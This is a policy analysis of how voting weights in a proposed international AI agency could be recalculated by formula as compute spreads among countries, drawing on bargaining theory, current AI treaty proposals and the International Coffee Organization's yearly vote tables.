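# Recalculating votes in an international AI agency by formula as AI capacity spreads

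## Weighted votes and the problem of keeping them up to date

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set rules for advanced AI, inspect the data centres where companies train it, or build it on behalf of several governments. Only a few countries design or make the most advanced chips, or house them in large numbers. One vote per member state would fit this distribution poorly, because the many states with almost none of these chips could outvote the few that hold most of them.

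Weighted voting is the usual alternative. Each member's share of the votes, its voting weight, depends on something measurable, such as money paid in, trade or population. In an AI agency the measure could be compute (the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems), chip production or investment. These quantities change quickly, so weights that match them in the year the agreement is signed may look arbitrary five years later. The agency can recalculate the votes by formula on a fixed schedule, or its members can renegotiate them from time to time.

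### How weighted votes work

After the Second World War, about a fifth of intergovernmental organisations used weighted voting, while 45% decided by a majority of equal votes and 35% by unanimity. These figures come from *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Weighted voting is most common in development banks and in organisations that manage trade in a commodity. Some large scientific projects also use it. At ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and no other member has much more than 10%.

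Many weighted bodies soften the inequality with basic votes, which go equally to every member whatever its size. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank's main lending arm they make up about 5% of the total. If basic votes are a share *b* of all votes, the body has *n* members, and a member has a share *s* of the measured quantity, that member's weight is

*w = b/n + (1 − b)s*.

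In an agency of 100 members where basic votes make up 5% of the total (*b* = 5%), a country with 40% of the world's compute would hold 38.05% of the votes. A country with 0.01% of the compute would hold about 0.06%, six times its share of the hardware. Raising *b* to 20% would reduce the large country's share to 32.2% and increase the small country's to about 0.2%. If a treaty fixes the number of basic votes per member instead of their share of the total, that share shrinks whenever the other votes grow.

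How much power a member's weighted vote gives it depends on how many votes a decision needs. Some decisions need more than half the votes, while others need a supermajority, such as two-thirds or 85%. A blocking minority is a share of votes large enough to stop a decision, which means more than 15% when the threshold is 85%. At the IMF, the 85% threshold applies to amendments to the founding treaty and changes to quotas, the financial shares from which members' votes derive. The United States is the only country with enough votes to block these decisions alone. Some bodies add a second test, as in the Council of the EU, where most decisions need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population.

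Because of thresholds, a member's voting weight can differ from its voting power, which is how often its vote can decide the outcome. If three members hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the votes and decisions need 70%, the first member can pass a measure with either of the others, so the smallest sometimes has the deciding vote. If the weights are then recalculated to 45%, 35% and 20%, a measure passes only when the first two members both support it, so the smallest member has no voting power even though its weight has doubled. Similarly, in a body with an 85% threshold, a member keeps its veto when its share falls from 25% to 16%, but loses it when its share falls from 16% to 14%.

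Powerful states ask for weighted votes because they have the most to lose from being outvoted and the least need to join. Forethought's overview gives two examples. The United States could have built a satellite communications system alone, but it accepted some limits on its control in exchange for the public-relations value of an international organisation, Intelsat. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, apparently because the agency did not adopt weighted voting.

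Weaker states have good grounds for objecting to weighted votes, which let a few large members make decisions at their expense. Developing countries campaigned against such rules in the 1960s and 1970s. Forethought also acknowledges that states may tolerate weighted votes only in lending bodies, or where members contribute substantial money. Members would probably contribute that much to a joint AI laboratory but not to an inspectorate with a modest budget, so capacity-weighted votes are harder to justify in an inspectorate.

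### Formula, data and adopting act

Updating the weights involves a formula, data and an adopting act, and a treaty can automate any of these without automating the rest.

The formula turns measurements into a calculated share, the share of votes a member should have, which may differ from its actual share. Even a simple-looking formula contains political choices. The IMF's formula combines the size of a member's economy with its openness, the variability of its receipts and capital flows, and its reserves, then raises the result to the power 0.95. This last step narrows the differences between members, so a member that scored ten times as high as another before it scores about 8.9 times as high afterward.

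The data are also open to dispute. Somebody has to choose which years' figures enter the formula (the base period) and how to decide which state gets credit for a data centre (the attribution rule). If an American company owns a facility in the Gulf and rents it to customers in Europe, credit would go to a Gulf state by location, to the United States by ownership, or to European states by use.

The adopting act is the formal decision by which a body puts newly calculated weights into force. It may need a higher majority than any other decision the body makes. The IMF requires 85% for quota changes, and ITER requires unanimity to adopt the voting system itself. Updates stall most easily at this step because members vote on the new weights using the old ones. In the three-member example, a move from 60/30/10 to 45/35/20 would need 70% under the existing weights, so the member about to lose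 15 points could block it alone, even with a precise formula and audited data.

### If nobody acts

How automatic an arrangement really is depends on what happens when the date for an update arrives and the members do nothing.

In the most automatic design, the treaty specifies the formula, the data and the date, and the new weights apply once the secretariat has done the arithmetic. Intelsat's yearly share changes worked roughly this way. Inaction favours the rising member, and an incumbent (a member whose current weight exceeds its calculated share) can keep its weight only by gathering enough votes to amend the treaty. However, nobody gets a chance to catch a bad result before it takes effect, so the outcome depends entirely on the formula and the data. The treaty also needs a fallback for missing figures, or an incumbent could delay the update by failing to report.

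A treaty can instead oblige a council to adopt the calculated weights. If the council complies, the result is the same. If it does not, the old weights stay in place and the council is in breach. How much the breach matters depends on whether any court or arbitrator can hear a complaint, but an incumbent still has to defend breaking a rule rather than simply reject a proposal. The treaty could also say that the calculated weights apply if the council has not acted by a certain date, which would make the change automatic.

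The weakest way to use a formula is as a benchmark. Members use it to calculate shares and then bargain over how far to move towards them, as they do in IMF and World Bank reviews. If the bargaining fails, the old weights continue without anyone breaking a rule, so members that the old weights favour can simply wait.

These arrangements can look alike on paper because all of them may have a formula and a timetable. But a clause that has members "review" the weights every five years only requires them to meet, not to change the weights.

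### Votes in the proposals for AI bodies

None of the three proposals below contains a clause that recalculates votes from measured AI capacity, and two of them have no weighted votes.

The exception is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a plain-English draft treaty for a body named "Intelsat for AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and votes would be based on equity. The draft gives exact shares, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

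| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together: the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half in equal amounts per country and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only; companies get none |

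A country is in good standing if it has not tried to train very large models without permission and has not attacked members. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that will build the AI, setting limits on the values that developers train into it, releasing it and amending the treaty. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed.

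But not every share carries a vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 points of voting equity would remain, and if only voting equity counted, the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States could then make major decisions by itself. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a safeguard against this by requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty text omits it. The draft also leaves open how to count shares without votes.

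The weights in this design change when somebody buys equity, but building data centres does not affect them. The 52% is a negotiated figure. Forethought defends it as politically feasible and as a reflection of American dominance in AI, yet nothing in the draft would lower it if that dominance faded. China could join as a non-founding member, but however fast its chip production grew, its votes could not exceed what it bought of the 23% plus its portion of the 10%. Only the five points allocated by population depend on an outside statistic, and the draft has no timetable for updating them.

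Leaving out recalculation is defensible because the project would decide where its own data centres go. Half would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so each country's share of votes could not differ very much from its share of the project's compute. This argument does not apply to capacity outside the project, such as chip factories and the data centres of countries that never joined.

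Instead, the draft's terms are provisional, and members must negotiate replacements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee would rule, if necessary, on whether AGI has arrived. The draft has no fallback if members miss the deadline. Since amendments need two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block any replacement it disliked, and a deadlock would most likely leave the provisional shares in place. Forethought took the name and much of the structure from Intelsat, but left out the yearly adjustment of shares.

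Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The proposal covers the agency's tasks and the stages of building it, but sets no voting rule. If the agency copied the IAEA's General Conference, each state would have one vote.

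Belfield discusses votes for a separate project in which the United States and its allies would develop AI together. The options are consensus, one vote per state, and a system like the IMF's, in which each state gets basic votes plus more according to its contributions. Belfield thinks all three are unlikely because each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies could still object or leave, and their influence would depend on their bargaining position. An ally whose chip factories became harder to replace would gain influence without any formal update.

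The third proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council acts by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Other states with leverage over AI might join the council later, but the draft leaves that to negotiation. A country whose capacity grew would have no vote on the council until it negotiated a seat, and would then have a veto, whereas weighted votes could give it a level of influence between the two.

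China's own initiative has gone further than any of these. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Its founding members include Indonesia, and outside Africa and Asia, The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists only Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the decision published in the newspaper 北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026).

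The official summary in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions a commitment to "extensive consultation" but gives no voting rule, so the organisation isn't evidence for or against recalculating votes. Because the United States is not a member, votes in proportion to compute would probably give China a majority on its own, and that alone may be enough for the other members to prefer a different rule.

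The designers of these bodies do expect numbers to go out of date. Forethought's draft lets the project change the size of training run that needs its approval. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the technical body change similar limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Their draft would also collect much of the data that a voting formula would need. Each government would have to register the location, type and quantity of chips in every cluster in its jurisdiction with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and update the register at least every 90 days. This would in effect be a quarterly count of each country's compute, based on where the chips are located. Belfield proposes a comparable registry of chip sales and ownership, which could begin with reports from six companies. Either registry could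 supply data for a voting formula, but neither proposal includes one.

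## Theory: why members resist losing votes, and when a rule agreed in advance can hold

Governments could see from a quarterly count of chips which of them was gaining on the others, but the count would not oblige any of them to give up votes. A member that loses votes in an update has less influence for as long as the new weights last, and usually gets nothing in return. Whether it accepts the loss depends on its alternatives.

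### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose an agency needs a two-thirds majority to change how votes are divided among its members. An incumbent has 40% of the votes. A rising state has 20% and expects its share of the world's compute to double within ten years. At the founding, the incumbent can promise to give up votes when that happens. But the members will vote on the change under the old weights, so the incumbent can block it with its 40%.

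The rising state can try to win the incumbent's agreement by promising to pay for its new votes in instalments, or never to use them against the incumbent's main interests. This promise is no more credible than the incumbent's, because the rising state can break it once it has the votes. Both states might prefer a bargain that each side kept, but neither can bind its own future government.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when it makes a bargain fail. In the model, two states divide a benefit of size 1 in every period. They can agree on today's division but cannot bind themselves to later ones. Either state can go to war instead, which gives it an expected share of all future benefits but destroys part of the total.

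Let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit next period. The whole stream of benefits is then worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). Let *M*ᵢ(*t*) be what the incumbent could secure by fighting at time *t*, and *M*ᵣ(*t*) what the rising state could secure. To avoid a war, the rising state must offer the incumbent at least *M*ᵢ(*t*). It can hand over all of today's benefit. Out of the future it can credibly promise only *δ*[*B* − *M*ᵣ(*t*+1)], because it could take back anything more by fighting later. If today's benefit and that promise together come to less than *M*ᵢ(*t*), the incumbent fights while it is still strong. Rearranging gives the condition for breakdown:

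*δM*ᵣ(*t*+1) − *M*ᵣ(*t*) > *B* − [*M*ᵣ(*t*) + *M*ᵢ(*t*)].

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side measures the losses the two states avoid by not fighting. Both states in the model are rational and well informed.

If a war would destroy 20% of the benefits and both states are very patient, the incumbent fights only if it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy only 5%, a drop of just over 5 points is enough. A member of a voting body can hold its position with much less damage than a war would cause. It gives up little more than some goodwill by voting against an update, so a fairly small expected loss of votes should be enough to stall a review. The comparison is loose because a war in Powell's model settles the division for good, while a blocked update can come back at the next review, though the incumbent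 can block it again.

The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, cites studies of parties that controlled a legislature and expected to lose it. These parties tended to lock in their policies, for example by giving a governor from their own side a veto over individual budget items. Powell thinks the findings have little bearing on civil wars, because they depend on strong institutions in which a few seats can transfer control. An agency with weighted votes and fixed thresholds is closer to a legislature in this respect, so the evidence probably applies better there than to most international conflicts.

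Votes also help a member win the next dispute over votes. Powell discusses a similar problem with territory that gives its holder a military advantage, such as the Golan Heights. James Fearon, another political scientist, showed that two states bargaining over such territory need not fight if each small concession shifts the military balance only slightly. The stronger side takes what it wants in steps, none of which is worth a war. Bargaining can fail if one step, such as ceding a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply.

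A member whose voting weight is shrinking suddenly loses power when it can no longer veto decisions. Change limits (caps on how far a weight can move in one recalculation) would delay this loss but not make it gradual, so a treaty may have to deal with vetoes separately from weights.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that if states can negotiate over the sources of their power, a rising state can limit its own future strength and the commitment problem never arises. A demilitarized zone is one such limit. Members of an agency are well placed to do this with votes, since the treaty creates the votes. They could cap the rising state's weight, or guarantee the incumbent a veto on a few subjects. They would find it harder to negotiate over compute, and a state that leaves the agency keeps its data centres.

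### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Members accept a formula more easily when none of them knows whom it will favour. Suppose an update will move 8 points of voting weight from one member to another, each point is worth 1 unit to either of them, and both gain 2 units from having up-to-date weights because other states take the agency's decisions more seriously. If each has an even chance of losing the points, each expects to gain 2 units overall, and both sign. A member that puts its chance of losing the points at 90% expects to lose 4.4 units overall and refuses. A member will sign as long as it puts that chance below 62.5%, so it can accept the formula even if it thinks it is somewhat more likely to lose points than to gain them.

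There is less doubt about how shares of AI capacity will shift. Governments negotiating a treaty now can see that China is building up its own chip production and that Gulf states are building large data centres. They may disagree about the pace, but the United States can guess which way its share will move without knowing how fast. A treaty could restore some of the doubt by putting off the first recalculation for ten years or so, since forecasts over that period are poor. The drawback is that the founding weights would stay in force until then.

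Doubt about who gains can also disappear after everyone has signed. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model an agreement that favours one of two parties, although neither knows which at the start. They learn as disputes arise, and either can leave at any time. A party joins if it is optimistic enough that it is the favoured one, and leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that it isn't. Publishing compute counts frequently would make recalculation more accurate, but the losers would also find out sooner that they were losing.

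Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that do not know how an agreement will divide the gains and find out by living with it. The greater this uncertainty, the more they prefer a limited term followed by renegotiation. But if results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the parties learn little from experience and renegotiation is worth less to them.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested a related model on a random sample of agreements from the major areas of international relations. States set limited terms more often when uncertainty and risk aversion were greater, and less often when such terms were burdensome. In the sample in Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had an end date. Uncertainty is probably not the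 only cause. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* attributes much of the choice of duration to states' existing legal and institutional ties.

These findings support renegotiation, but not a review that leaves the old weights in place if talks fail. When an agreement with an end date expires, the incumbent loses its votes along with everyone else, so it has a reason to settle. A treaty could create the same incentive by making the voting weights expire.

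The findings also help separate uncertainty about who will gain, which makes a fixed formula easier to accept, from uncertainty about what to measure, which makes it riskier. Chips may stop being a good measure of AI capacity, and a formula that counts them would keep moving votes anyway.

### Voting rules that members must want to obey

No court can force a powerful state to carry out a decision it voted against. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) ask which voting rules can work without outside enforcement.

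In their model, members repeatedly decide whether to act together, and the action succeeds only if all of them take part. Success brings each member a benefit *b*. Taking part costs a member less than *b* if it favours the action, and *h*, which is more than *b*, if it opposes the action. Each member knows only its own cost. Members choose the voting rule before they know which side of future questions they will be on. If any member refuses to carry out a decision, cooperation ends for good.

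An outvoted member saves *h* − *b* by refusing, and loses the value of all future cooperation. If *U* is the average value of one decision to a member, the member obeys when

*h* − *b* ≤ *δU*/(1 − *δ*).

In a simple example, three members decide by majority, and each has a benefit of 1 and a cost of either 0.5 or 1.6, with equal probability. When two are in favour, they gain 0.5 each and the third loses 0.6, a net gain of 0.4 for the group. Averaged over all possible votes, a decision is worth 0.1125 to a member. The outvoted member weighs the loss of 0.6 now against that average gain from each future decision, and obeys only if *δ* is at least 0.84. If governments discount the future by 10% a year, majority voting works in a body that decides every year (*δ* = 0.9) but fails in one that decides every two years (*δ* = 0.81).

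Maggi and Morelli find that when *δ* is too low to sustain the best majority rule, the members should require unanimity. A higher threshold short of unanimity does not help, because an outvoted member would still gain just as much by refusing to comply. Majority rule is easier to sustain where governments are stable, decisions are frequent and members tend to want the same things. In intermediate cases, the best arrangement can be to require unanimity for high-stakes questions and a majority for the rest.

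However, the model leaves out the main difficulty with recalculation. It assumes that members start out alike and that a member that loses votes now is no more likely than the others to lose them later. But an incumbent whose share of compute is visibly shrinking expects to keep losing votes. This reduces the value of its future membership, which is its only reason to follow the rule.

Maggi and Morelli discuss unequal members only informally. A state that would do well outside the organisation is harder to punish, so the best workable rule may have to give it a veto. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations (2020)* goes further and derives unequal voting weights from the need to give members incentives to take part. In some cases these weights resemble the distribution of voting power at the UN.

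This reasoning favours incumbents today, because the countries with the most compute can most easily do without an AI agency. If compute spreads, it will count against them, because more countries will be able to walk away. Voting weights fixed at the founding would then increasingly favour members that need the agency and give too few votes to members that don't.

### Voting rules that survive a vote

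Even if every member obeys the rules, members can vote to change them. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if the voters, using that rule, would not replace it with another.

Each voter in the model has some probability of favouring change on a future question, and the voters choose a rule before they know the question. Those more likely to want change prefer a lower threshold. If everyone has the same probability and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, however conservative the voters are. When voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. In an example with five voters, three want a threshold of two votes, one wants three and one wants four. If the threshold is three, the three voters who want two can lower it. The other two voters can then raise it back to three.

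In California, for example, school bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Barberà and Jackson recount that 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55% in 2000.

The remedy is a separate, higher threshold for changing the rules. Majority rule for ordinary business is always self-stable if changing it requires unanimity, and lower amendment thresholds work in many groups. Barberà and Jackson assume that all votes count equally and acknowledge that weighted votes are a harder problem. Their theorems therefore do not carry over directly to an AI agency with weighted votes.

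The basic test also applies here. Let *T* be the share of votes needed to change the rules, and *L* the combined voting share of the members that an update would hurt. In a negotiated review, these members can block the update if *L* is greater than 1 − *T*. Under automatic recalculation, the update goes ahead unless they can suspend the formula, which requires *L* to be at least *T*. A high threshold therefore protects the default outcome, which is the old vote shares in a negotiated review and the new ones under automatic recalculation. With a threshold of 85%, the losers need just over 15% of the votes to stop a negotiated update and 85% to stop an automatic one.

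A vote threshold for amendments cannot protect a rule from a member that can meet the threshold alone, as the United States could under Forethought's draft treaty. If a clause that recalculates votes automatically were added to that draft, it would last only as long as the United States wanted it to.

### Stay, block or leave

In a hypothetical agency with four members, adopting new weights in a review takes two-thirds of the votes, and so does suspending an automatic formula. An update is due, and the next will follow in five years.

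| Member | Current weight | Calculated share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 40% | 32% |
| Its ally | 15% | 12% |
| Rising state | 25% | 34% |
| Fourth member | 20% | 22% |

For the incumbent, five years of membership are worth 50 plus 1 for every percentage point of votes, or 90 at its current weight. Five years outside the agency are worth 70, after subtracting what it would lose by leaving. If it lawfully blocks an update, it loses 3 in goodwill. If it defied an automatic update, it would break the treaty and lose 15, because the other members would withhold information and access.

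| Incumbent's choice | Under negotiated review | Under automatic recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with 32% | 82 | 82 |
| Block or defy the update | 87 | 75 |
| Leave | 70 | 70 |

The incumbent blocks a loss of votes in a negotiated review but accepts the same loss under automatic recalculation. It loses 8 by accepting, but would lose 15 by defying the formula and 20 by leaving the agency. It also cannot lawfully suspend the formula, because it and its ally together hold only 55% of the votes.

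The two members that lose votes could overcome that last protection. The fourth member gains only 2 points from the update, so they could offer it something worth more than that and reach 75%. If suspension needed 80%, they would have to win over the rising state as well. But a threshold that high would make it hard to correct a bad formula.

So automatic recalculation holds if each member that loses votes would lose less by accepting the update than by defying it or leaving, and if the losers cannot gather enough votes, including any they can buy, to suspend the formula. Sometimes the relevant loss is the total over several updates. If the incumbent loses 8 points at every update, it accepts the first two. The third would reduce its share to 16% of the votes and the value of its membership to 66, so it would leave.

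It might even leave before the first update. Suppose it could build a successful rival agency now but not after its share of compute falls, and that the updates stop after the third. Staying is then worth 82 in the first period, 74 in the second and 66 in each later one, while leaving now is worth 70 in every period. Without discounting, leaving is better only over a horizon longer than thirty years. Most governments don't plan that far ahead, but one that regards AI as a matter of long-term security might.

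The incumbent may reject a much smaller cut in its votes if the cut ends its veto. A cut from 40% to 32% removes its power to block decisions that need two-thirds. If 15 of its 50 points depend on that veto, perhaps because it would not trust inspectors whose rules others could rewrite, accepting the update and staying is worth only 67, less than either defying the treaty or leaving. A cut to 34% would have preserved the veto, and staying would have been worth 84.

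### The case for negotiating

A formula changes only votes, whereas negotiators can also trade other things. In the example, the incumbent would accept 32% in a review in return for a little more than 5, the difference between what it gets by blocking and by staying. The rising state gains 9 points, so it could provide this and still benefit. It could pay money or accept duties such as more frequent inspections of its own data centres.

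Maggi and Morelli find that payments between members allow majority rule to work in bodies where it otherwise would not. But payments also give members a reason to oppose measures they favour, in the hope of compensation, and they do not make majority rule work when members care too little about the future. Paying in instalments raises the commitment problem again, so the rising state would have to pay most of the price before it received the votes or, as Powell notes of bargains in general, bring in outside money such as loans or aid. A single payment is hard to price because the votes would last through several updates and nobody knows what the agency will be deciding.

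The need for compliance is a stronger argument for requiring members' consent, at least in an inspectorate. A development bank already holds its members' money, but inspectors need a government to let them in, and a government that has just lost votes against its will may cooperate less. Forethought's review of voting structures associates unanimity with high compliance and weighted voting with lower compliance. This pattern comes from an informal survey of the literature, and it may partly reflect that unanimous bodies pass only what every member already wants. Still, it fits Maggi and Morelli's model, in which no member has to act against its own interests under unanimity.

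The agency also needs the rising state's consent, and a blocked review does nothing to secure it. If the state's votes stay at 25% while its compute grows, membership is worth no more to it, but being outside the agency is worth more. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts a treaty with high exit costs. A treaty that relies on such costs to keep incumbents in will therefore deter rising states unless it offers them something in exchange. Automatic recalculation is an obvious offer because it would give them more votes without their having to threaten to leave.

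Exit costs are of limited use. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the possibility that a state will leave lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but never so far that no state would ever leave. An AI agency might therefore do better to begin with modest powers than to try to lock its members in.

States can still bargain under automatic recalculation. In a negotiated review, the rising state has to compensate the incumbent for allowing the update, whereas under an automatic rule the incumbent has to compensate the rising state for giving it up. If compensation were easy to arrange and everyone trusted it, the choice between the two systems would mainly determine which state compensated the other. Because large compensation for votes is hard to arrange, the choice will often determine the voting weights as well.

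## Treaties that recalculate votes every year: coffee and communications satellites

The International Coffee Organization, an intergovernmental body, recalculates its members' votes from trade statistics every year. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, reset its members' investment shares each year according to how much they had used the network, and their votes changed accordingly. In both organizations, large members lost votes without a negotiation. But votes in the coffee organization carry little power today, and Intelsat paid its members for the shares they lost.

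### The coffee formula

The Organization works under the International Coffee Agreement 2007, which took effect in February 2011, according to the Council of the European Union's *Decisione (UE) 2026/1172 del Consiglio* (2026). Exporting members hold 1,000 votes between them and importing members hold another 1,000, so neither side gains on the other when its trade grows. Each member gets five basic votes. The treaty divides the remaining votes on each side in proportion to members' average exports or imports over the preceding four calendar years. If a side has *n* members and one of them has a share *s* of its trade, that member's votes are

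*5 + s(1,000 − 5n)*.

No member may hold two-thirds or more of the votes on its side.

Each July the secretariat sends members the trade figures it plans to use. For the coffee year that began in October 2025, the International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2025) covered 2021 to 2024 and gave members until 1 September to suggest changes backed by an official source. The secretariat uses these figures unless the members concerned object. It then calculates the votes, and the Council, in which every member sits, approves the result.

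This approval is an adopting act, but the treaty leaves the Council little to decide because it specifies both the formula and the base period. An incumbent also wouldn't clearly benefit from holding up approval. Under the successor treaty, the *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), each distribution of votes stays in effect for its own coffee year, so the incumbent would have no obvious right to keep its old votes, although the treaty doesn't say which votes would then apply.

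### Working through the 2022/23 votes

The International Coffee Organization's *Initial distribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2022/23* (2022) lists 42 exporters and seven importers. Each member received five basic votes, so these took up 210 of the exporters' 1,000 votes and left 790 to divide by trade. Brazil had 36.33% of exports, so it received 5 + 0.3633 × 790, or 292 votes. The importers' basic votes took up only 35 of their 1,000 and left 965 to divide by trade.

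| Member | Share of its side's trade | Votes without the cap | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 36.33% | 292 | 292 |
| Vietnam | 16.43% | 135 | 135 |
| Colombia | 11.66% | 97 | 97 |
| European Union | 76.92% | 747 | 666 |
| Japan | 7.41% | 76 | 102 |
| United Kingdom | 5.04% | 54 | 71 |

The EU lost 81 votes because of the cap, and these went to the other six importers. The cap also kept the EU at 666 votes in both the 2021/22 and 2025/26 tables, although its share of imports rose from 68.85% to 81.88%. Between July and October 2025, the secretariat raised its estimate of the EU's average imports from 81 million to 104 million bags, which also left the EU's votes unchanged.

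A cap like this lets a leading member's share fall for a while before it loses votes. With seven importers, the EU would start to lose votes only when its share of imports fell below about 68.5%. If an AI agency capped a country with 60% of the world's compute at 40% of the votes, that country could lose a large part of its lead before an update reduced its votes. This might make automatic recalculation easier for the leading country to accept, but rising members would wait longer to gain votes.

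### Votes that change when trade does not

The Organization also recalculates votes when a member falls behind with its dues. In September 2022, sixteen exporters were more than 21 months in arrears. They accounted for only 2% of exports but held 95 of the exporters' 1,000 votes, mostly basic votes. When the Organization suspended them, the number of basic votes fell from 210 to 130, which left 870 to divide by trade. Brazil's share of the remaining exports rose slightly, to 37.07%. Its 5 basic votes plus 37.07% of the 870 gave it 327 votes, 35 more than before the suspension.

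Those votes could give Brazil a veto. Under the 2022 agreement, a decision without consensus needs 70% of the votes on each side. Brazil could block a decision alone with 327 votes but not with 292, because the other exporters would then hold 708 of the 1,000 exporter votes. The International Coffee Organization's *Initial distribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2021/22* (2022) shows that suspensions raised Brazil from 274 votes to 299, just short of a veto.

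Votes swung more widely in 2013. On 1 March Brazil had no votes because it owed £2,768, while Vietnam had 254, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2012/13* (2013). By 31 July Brazil had regained its rights and had 416 votes, while Vietnam had fallen behind on its payments and had none, according to a second table with the same title (International Coffee Organization, 2013). On 4 September Vietnam had votes again, 156 in all (International Coffee Organization, 2013). Vietnam's export figures were the same throughout. That March, the Council decided to let the executive director overlook a shortfall of up to £1,000 or 5% of a member's contribution, whichever was greater.

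The importers' cap made these swings worse. The United States, which has since left the agreement, had 273 votes in March 2013 but had lost them by July because it was in arrears. The EU was already at its limit, so four small importers shared the American votes. Switzerland rose from 29 votes to 186, or 19% of the importers' total, though it accounted for about 3% of the remaining imports. If the Organization had cancelled the American votes instead of redistributing them, the EU would have held 92% of the rest.

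An AI agency might suspend members that refuse to report their data centres. With only a few large members, one suspension could give another member a veto or control of the agency, so the treaty would need to set out in advance what happens to the suspended votes.

### How closely the votes followed Vietnam

Vietnam produced fewer than two million 60-kilogram bags of coffee a year in the early 1990s and later more than 25 million, according to a country profile published by Vicofa, the Vietnamese coffee association. Vietnam is therefore a good test of whether the formula can keep up with a new producer.

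The four-year average makes votes lag behind changes in trade. The votes for the 2022/23 coffee year used trade from 2018 to 2021. The midpoint of that period was the end of 2019 and the midpoint of the coffee year was the end of March 2023, so the votes reflected trade from about three and a quarter years earlier, on average.

A four-year average can understate the position of a fast-growing exporter. Vietnam exported 3.2 million bags in 1994/95 and 6.6 million in 1998/99, according to figures from the Organization reproduced in Mandala Projects' *Vietnam coffee*. Its exports averaged 4.7 million bags over the four years to 1997/98, 28% less than it exported the following year. Votes calculated from that average would have understated Vietnam's position by roughly as much.

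By the time the 2007 agreement took effect, the average had caught up with Vietnam's actual exports. Vietnam's first votes under that agreement, in March 2011, were based on average exports of 16.2 million bags, close to the million tonnes a year (16.7 million bags) that the People's Army Newspaper (2011) reported for about the same period.

The later figures come from the International Coffee Organization's yearly tables. Some suspensions raised the 2011 figure (International Coffee Organization, 2011). The others are votes before suspensions, including those for 2013/14 (International Coffee Organization, 2013), 2024/25 (International Coffee Organization, 2024) and 2025/26 (International Coffee Organization, *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26*, 2025).

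| Coffee year | Vietnam's average recorded exports (million bags) | Share of exports | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010/11 (March) | 16.2 | 19.5% | 178 |
| 2013/14 | 18.6 | 19.0% | 158 |
| 2021/22 | 20.9 | 18.7% | 153 |
| 2022/23 | 18.1 | 16.4% | 135 |
| 2024/25 | 12.2 | 11.8% | 98 |
| 2025/26 | 11.1 | 10.6% | 89 |

Vietnam lost more than 40% of its votes between 2021/22 and 2025/26 because its recorded exports had fallen. The International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2022) shows them dropping from 27.8 million bags in 2018 to 11.7 million in 2021. If the formula had used 2021 alone, Vietnam would have had about 95 votes in 2022/23 instead of 135. Its votes took two more years to fall to about that level.

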